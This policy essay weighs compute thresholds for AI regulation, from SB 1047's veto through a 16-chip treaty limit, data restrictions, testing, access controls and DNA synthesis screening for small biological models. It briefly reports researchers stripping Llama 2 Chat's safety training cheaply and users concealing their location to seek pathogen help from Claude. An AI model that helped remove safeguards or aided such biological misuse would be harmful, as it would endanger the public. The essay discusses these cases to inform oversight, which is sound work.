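In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered AI models that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost at least $100 million. Their developers, and the companies supplying the computing power, would have had to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

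If Newsom was right, some of the most dangerous capabilities don't need many chips, and the first premise of compute governance is false. Sastry and colleagues concede part of the point, writing that measures aimed at chips could not reliably reach the hardware needed to train or run a small specialised model.

Newsom's objection is a better argument for adding rules than for rejecting the bill. A law on large models doesn't stop a legislature from passing another law on small ones, and the veto left California with neither. Newsom also gave no example of a dangerous small model in his veto message, though he did ask for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

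### How strong is the evidence of danger?

Most of the worry about small models concerns biology and chemistry, where some of the feared capabilities already exist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected towards toxic molecules, and which listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. Other researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. Evo 2 was trained with far less compute than the thresholds in California's and Europe's laws.

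A list of molecules or a virus that attacks bacteria is still far from a weapon. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain of steps in which someone starts with an intention and an idea, obtains a digital design, turns it into something living, and then grows and tests it. A biological AI model helps mainly with the design.

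The physical steps remain difficult even with AI advice. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access got slightly further on some steps. According to a later analysis, such studies understate the risk because practical know-how is less of a barrier than people assume. In another study, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-only tasks as novices with only the internet. All of this research tested general-purpose models, so it provides some evidence of how hard laboratory work is, but very little of what a small specialised model adds.

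The same is true of the known attempts at misuse. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence that some people are willing to try, but because Claude is a large general-purpose model, they aren't evidence that a small model would have been enough.

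*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) accepts that biological models lower barriers to misuse but calls the size of the effect contested. That seems the fairest reading. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that pathogens and toxins can already cause widespread harm without AI.

Small models in other fields can also do harm, usually on a smaller scale. Sastry and colleagues mention that an image generator can run on a phone, which makes convincing fakes easier to produce. A military targeting system could kill many people, but an army that buys one must also buy the weapons it directs.

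The first premise is too strong, since some worrying capabilities need only a few chips. But nobody has shown that a small model alone enables a catastrophe. This evidence can justify cheap, targeted precautions, but it is a weak basis for monitoring everyone who owns a few chips.

### Could governments monitor smaller clusters?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The institute fears that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary servers.

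The treaty also limits the size of training runs. The largest undeclared cluster, 16 H100s, would perform about 5.4×10¹⁵ operations a second at 34% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The third column shows how long each training run would take at that speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Treaty rule | Time on 16 H100s | Biological models of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Up to 3 weeks | RoseTTAFold, AlphaFold 2 |
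| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 3 weeks to 6 years | AlphaFold 3, ESMC, xTrimoPGLM-100B |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited unless exempt | More than 6 years | ESM3, EDEN, Evo 2 |

A run of 10²³ FLOP, the former US reporting threshold for biological models, would take about seven months. Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. With those assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

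RoseTTAFold would fall below both limits. Sixteen H100s could train it in less than a day by the published estimate, or in about three days by the more cautious one. AlphaFold 2 would take between five and six days. A developer would need approval for a model the size of AlphaFold 3, but could train it illegally on 16 undeclared chips in a little over three months.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips with superintelligence in mind, and their reasons are sensible for that purpose. An undeclared cluster would take so long to reach the prohibited level that few people would try. Very few individuals own that many chips, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident. Enforcement also gets harder as clusters shrink. According to the proposal, sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The proposal allows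 two years for registering clusters of 16 to 100 chips and does not try to register single chips.

A fixed limit would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a cluster of five or six H100s could do after one year what 16 can do now, and two could do it after two years. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. They doubt that governments could ever monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

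### How many owners would the treaty cover?

The number 16 makes the definition sound narrower than it is. A cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Three servers of older A100s with 80 gigabytes per chip would qualify, although their combined speed is only that of about eight H100s. Four of Nvidia's Rubin chips would qualify on speed alone.

Most large research universities are probably well over the limit. UT Austin's *UT eclipses 5000 GPUs to increase dominance in open source AI* (2025) announced a total more than 300 times the limit. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 320 H100s in one of Singapore's national systems and 608 of a similar Nvidia chip in DeltaAI, an academic system in Illinois. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers more than 50 leading American institutions, describes university systems as under-resourced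 compared with those of national laboratories and large technology companies, but a university needs only three servers to be covered.

Nobody has counted the owners, so the total is a rough estimate. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 could have filled about 940,000 clusters of 16, but Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* notes that cloud companies and AI laboratories own most of the large systems. If 2–10% of the chips were in clusters of 16 to 1,000, with an average of 100 chips each, there would be 3,000 to 15,000 such clusters. Universities might own 500 to 1,500 of them, and companies, hospitals and public institutes the rest. These inputs are guesses, and the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

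For comparison, Scher and colleagues say that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The treaty would reduce the number of places to inspect by moving small clusters into larger data centres, where their owners could still use them remotely. But each owner would have to register the chips, hand over physical control of them and accept monitoring.

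### Objections to the 16-chip limit

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the usual objection to schemes like this, which is that they require a surveillance state. The essay defends Plan A, a different proposal for an American and Chinese agreement on AI, by comparing chip rules with the rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't destroyed anyone's freedom. The essay also points out that in January 2026 the American government introduced customer checks and independent chip testing for certain chip exports, and that hardly anyone complained.

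That reply is convincing for chip factories and companies the size of Google, which are Plan A's main concern, but less so for a hospital that has to send its servers away. Under the 16-chip treaty, a laboratory that wanted to train a model the size of AlphaFold 3 would also have to show officials all its code and data, and get written approval on site from both American and Chinese inspectors. Universities and drug companies could reasonably worry about patient records and trade secrets, even though the draft limits copying and disclosure.

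The treaty could also block useful work. ESM3, EDEN and Evo 2 were each trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a similar model would be illegal without an exemption. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for medical technology and other activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe. But officials can't judge whether a biological model is safe from the number of chips used to train it, so they would need another way to assess its hazards when deciding on exemptions.

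Lowering the limit further wouldn't solve this. Training AlphaFold 2 would take about 90 days on one H100, so a limit low enough to cover it would have to apply to single chips. Even that limit wouldn't cover people who download a trained model and modify it. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a language model whose weights Meta had published.

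A limit of sixteen chips is defensible for a treaty against superintelligence, if one accepts the case for such a treaty. But it does little about small biological models, and it covers thousands of harmless chip owners. The remaining options apply at other stages, from data collection to the manufacture of a physical product.

### Limits on hazardous training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, as Evo 2's developers did with certain viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) later found that such filtering may not be enough by itself, because further training can restore some of what the developer left out.

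Filtering training data still takes few resources, and it may stop people who can run a model but can't retrain one. Its main weakness is that developers can't control what others add to a model after downloading it. It also depends on each developer being willing to do it, and a team that studies viruses to make vaccines may need the data that another team excludes.

Data holders can also restrict who gets their data. This won't work for genomes that thousands of laboratories have already copied, but it is more promising for new measurements, which are expensive and come from relatively few places. A research funder could decide before an experiment starts that only approved scientists will get the most sensitive results. Hospitals and research agencies already handle patient data in a similar way.

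Data is a good target for oversight in biology because it often limits a model more than chips do. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data as a distinct part of its plan for preventing biological threats, separate from rules on AI tools and on DNA synthesis.

Restricting access to data burdens legitimate research. Vaccine developers need to know how pathogens change, and slower access to data could delay their work in an outbreak. Restrictions therefore make most sense for a small body of new, clearly hazardous results. Specialists would have to keep the list of restricted results current, and other countries would have to adopt similar restrictions, or the same measurements could appear in an open database abroad.

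### Testing before release

Newsom wanted regulators to look at a system's actual risks, which means somebody has to test it. The developer can run the tests, or a government or independent laboratory can. Few developers of biological models report having tested them.

Part of the problem is that testers have no agreed list of what to look for. Chan and colleagues say that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistent boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities. They recommend concentrating on abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, since most biological models do not have them. They also want testers to report results separately for novices, trained scientists and well-equipped groups, since a tool that is no use to a novice might save an expert months of work.

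The number of models is another difficulty. Those in Epoch AI's survey appeared at roughly 70 a month. Training a model like RoseTTAFold is now so cheap that a few hours of a specialist's time could easily cost more, so full laboratory tests for every model would be unreasonable. A short questionnaire could be enough to clear most of them, with detailed tests reserved for the few that raise concern.

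Hattab suggests that researchers and their institutions do this first check. They would identify possible misuse, weigh it against the benefits, and repeat the review as the project develops. Universities already have committees for experiments on people and for laboratory safety, and funders or journals could insist on seeing the review. But a university benefits from its researchers' publications, so it has a reason to be lenient. A private group that wants neither a grant nor a publication could ignore the system.

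When a test finds a problem, the developer may not know how to fix it. Chan and colleagues report that methods for making chatbots safe transfer poorly to biological models. A chatbot can refuse a request that describes a harmful purpose, but a DNA model is given a string of letters to continue, with no stated purpose to judge. For biological models, the practical response to a bad result is often to delay release or limit access.

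### Controlled access

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website. The developer can then check who they are, block some requests and close accounts. Anthropic found the five cases involving pathogens and toxins on this kind of service. If those users had been running a downloaded model, its developer would not have seen what they were doing with it.

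Few developers of biological models work this way. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers don't seem to be holding back the riskier ones. Some may never have considered doing so, and others may have decided that openness was worth the risk.

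Open models have large benefits because other scientists can check them, run them on private data and adapt them to new problems. Restricting every tool would slow a lot of useful work for a small gain in safety.

Access controls are also less effective when the model is easy to reproduce. If training takes eight chips and public data, a determined group can train its own version instead of applying for permission. Controls are more useful for a model that depends on private data or rare expertise, or that took several hundred chips to train. A developer can open a restricted model later but can't recall one that people have downloaded. For a small number of advanced models, restricting access for a few months while outsiders test them would be a reasonable compromise.

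Researchers are looking for safeguards that still work after someone downloads a model. Chan and colleagues mention methods that make a model forget hazardous knowledge and others that make its weights harder to retrain. If these methods become reliable, developers could release more models openly. At present, the methods are too uncertain to replace restricted access for a model that testers consider dangerous.

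### DNA synthesis screening

A digital design for a gene or virus does nothing until someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialist companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer before filling the order. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point between computer design and the physical world.

Screening has a great advantage over the measures discussed so far because it doesn't depend on how many chips were used to train a model. The company checks an order the same way whether the design came from a model trained on eight chips, a model trained on 100,000, or a person with a textbook. Screening also happens close to the point of harm, so while thousands of people may download a biological model for good reasons, only someone who wants a hazardous sequence has to get past the check.

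DNA screening has gaps, though. Many companies now sell DNA, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that make it. One careless supplier can undermine the others' screening, so voluntary screening is weaker than a rule that covers all suppliers and the machines. Many screening systems also work mainly by comparing an order with known hazardous sequences. Chan and colleagues warn that AI design makes this approach less reliable, since a new sequence may resemble nothing on the list. Screening companies will need better ways to judge what a sequence does, and AI may help.

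It is hard to say how well screening has worked. When a supplier refuses an order, there is no resulting harm to count, and the supplier may never learn whether the customer was malicious or just careless with the paperwork. The case for screening rests more on the stage at which it happens, when a customer places an order, than on measured success.

It also can't cover every danger. The drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules designed chemicals, so the relevant check there is on chemical ingredients and equipment. CSET recommends mapping the steps that lead to harm in different scenarios and choosing policies that can be applied at several of those steps, whether or not AI is involved. Money spent this way would still be useful if fears about biological AI turned out to be exaggerated.

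### Deciding in advance how to respond

For all these measures, someone has to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to justify them. RAND, an American research organisation, published an "if-then" framework for this on 8 December 2026, in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026). The framework describes specific hazardous capabilities, sets a risk threshold for each and matches them to policy responses, so that governments and companies already know what they should do if a tool reaches a threshold. It also includes steps to take beforehand so that the response is ready when needed.

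According to the report, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in biological AI, and current rules can't react in near real time. Panjabi (2026) similarly argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* for clear triggers that would prompt action before a crisis. Participants at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also strongly supported the if-then approach and wanted specific, measurable signs of risk to replace broad hypothetical scenarios.

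Capability is a much better trigger for oversight of these models than compute. For example, Tencent's small protein model matched the much larger ESMC at predicting the effects of mutations. A compute threshold set between the two would cover only ESMC, while a test of that ability would treat them alike. The test would also exempt a large model that is harmless.

Overseeing models by their capabilities requires ongoing measurement, which is harder than counting chips. RAND is trying to track the risk continuously with its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which follows an earlier index it produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that researchers have put much more work into evaluating these risks than into practical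 steps for reducing them.

An if-then plan could also take effect too late. If testers discover a dangerous capability after release, nobody can recall the copies already distributed. New datasets may give earlier warning, because a model can't learn a difficult biological task without suitable examples. An agency that watched for such datasets could arrange tests before anyone released a model trained on them.

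The framework is too new to have a track record, and it has no force until a government or company adopts it. Its success will depend on who runs the tests and whether they can require a response or only recommend one. A university with one risky model and no legal duty might simply disagree with the result.

Even a good oversight system will miss some models. *Deterrence by Resilience* therefore has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding to them and recovering. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the computing power that governments can control to protect society from uses they can't control. For example, a large cluster could help scientists design vaccines and treatments faster.

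### Where oversight can act in each field

The last table shows how much practical control each point offers. "Strong" means a government could reach most of the relevant activity, "some" means it could reach part of it, and "weak" means it would miss most of it. The ratings are judgements based on the chip counts, data and developers described so far, and they do not measure how dangerous a field is. Weather forecasting, for example, needs no special oversight at any point.

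| Field | Chips | Data | Developer | Model release | Use | Physical production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Strong: often tens of thousands | Weak: much of it is public text | Strong: few companies at the frontier | Strong until the weights are public | Strong on the developer's servers, weak elsewhere | Some: depends on the misuse |
| Protein and DNA language models | Some: often 90 to 850 H100s for 90 days | Some: new hazardous data | Strong for the largest models | Some: many are open | Some: only on hosted services | Strong if all DNA suppliers screen orders |
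| Protein structure predictors | Weak: often fewer than 20 H100s | Weak: most structures are public | Some: many university groups | Some: many are open | Some: only on hosted services | Strong if all DNA suppliers screen orders |
| Video | Some: up to thousands | Weak: plentiful online | Some: large companies and small teams | Some: several are open | Some: fraud law and online platforms | None |
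| Images and speech | Weak: fewer than 150 H100s | Weak: plentiful online | Weak: many developers | Weak: good models are already open | Some: fraud law and online platforms | None |
| Robots | Weak for the robot training itself | Some: recordings of robots are scarce | Some: companies and universities | Some: several are open | Strong in workplaces and on roads | Strong: makers of robots and weapons |
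| Weather | Weak: fewer than 40 H100s | Some: a few agencies produce most of it | Some: companies, agencies and universities | Weak: small groups can train their own | Weak: anyone can run a small model | None |
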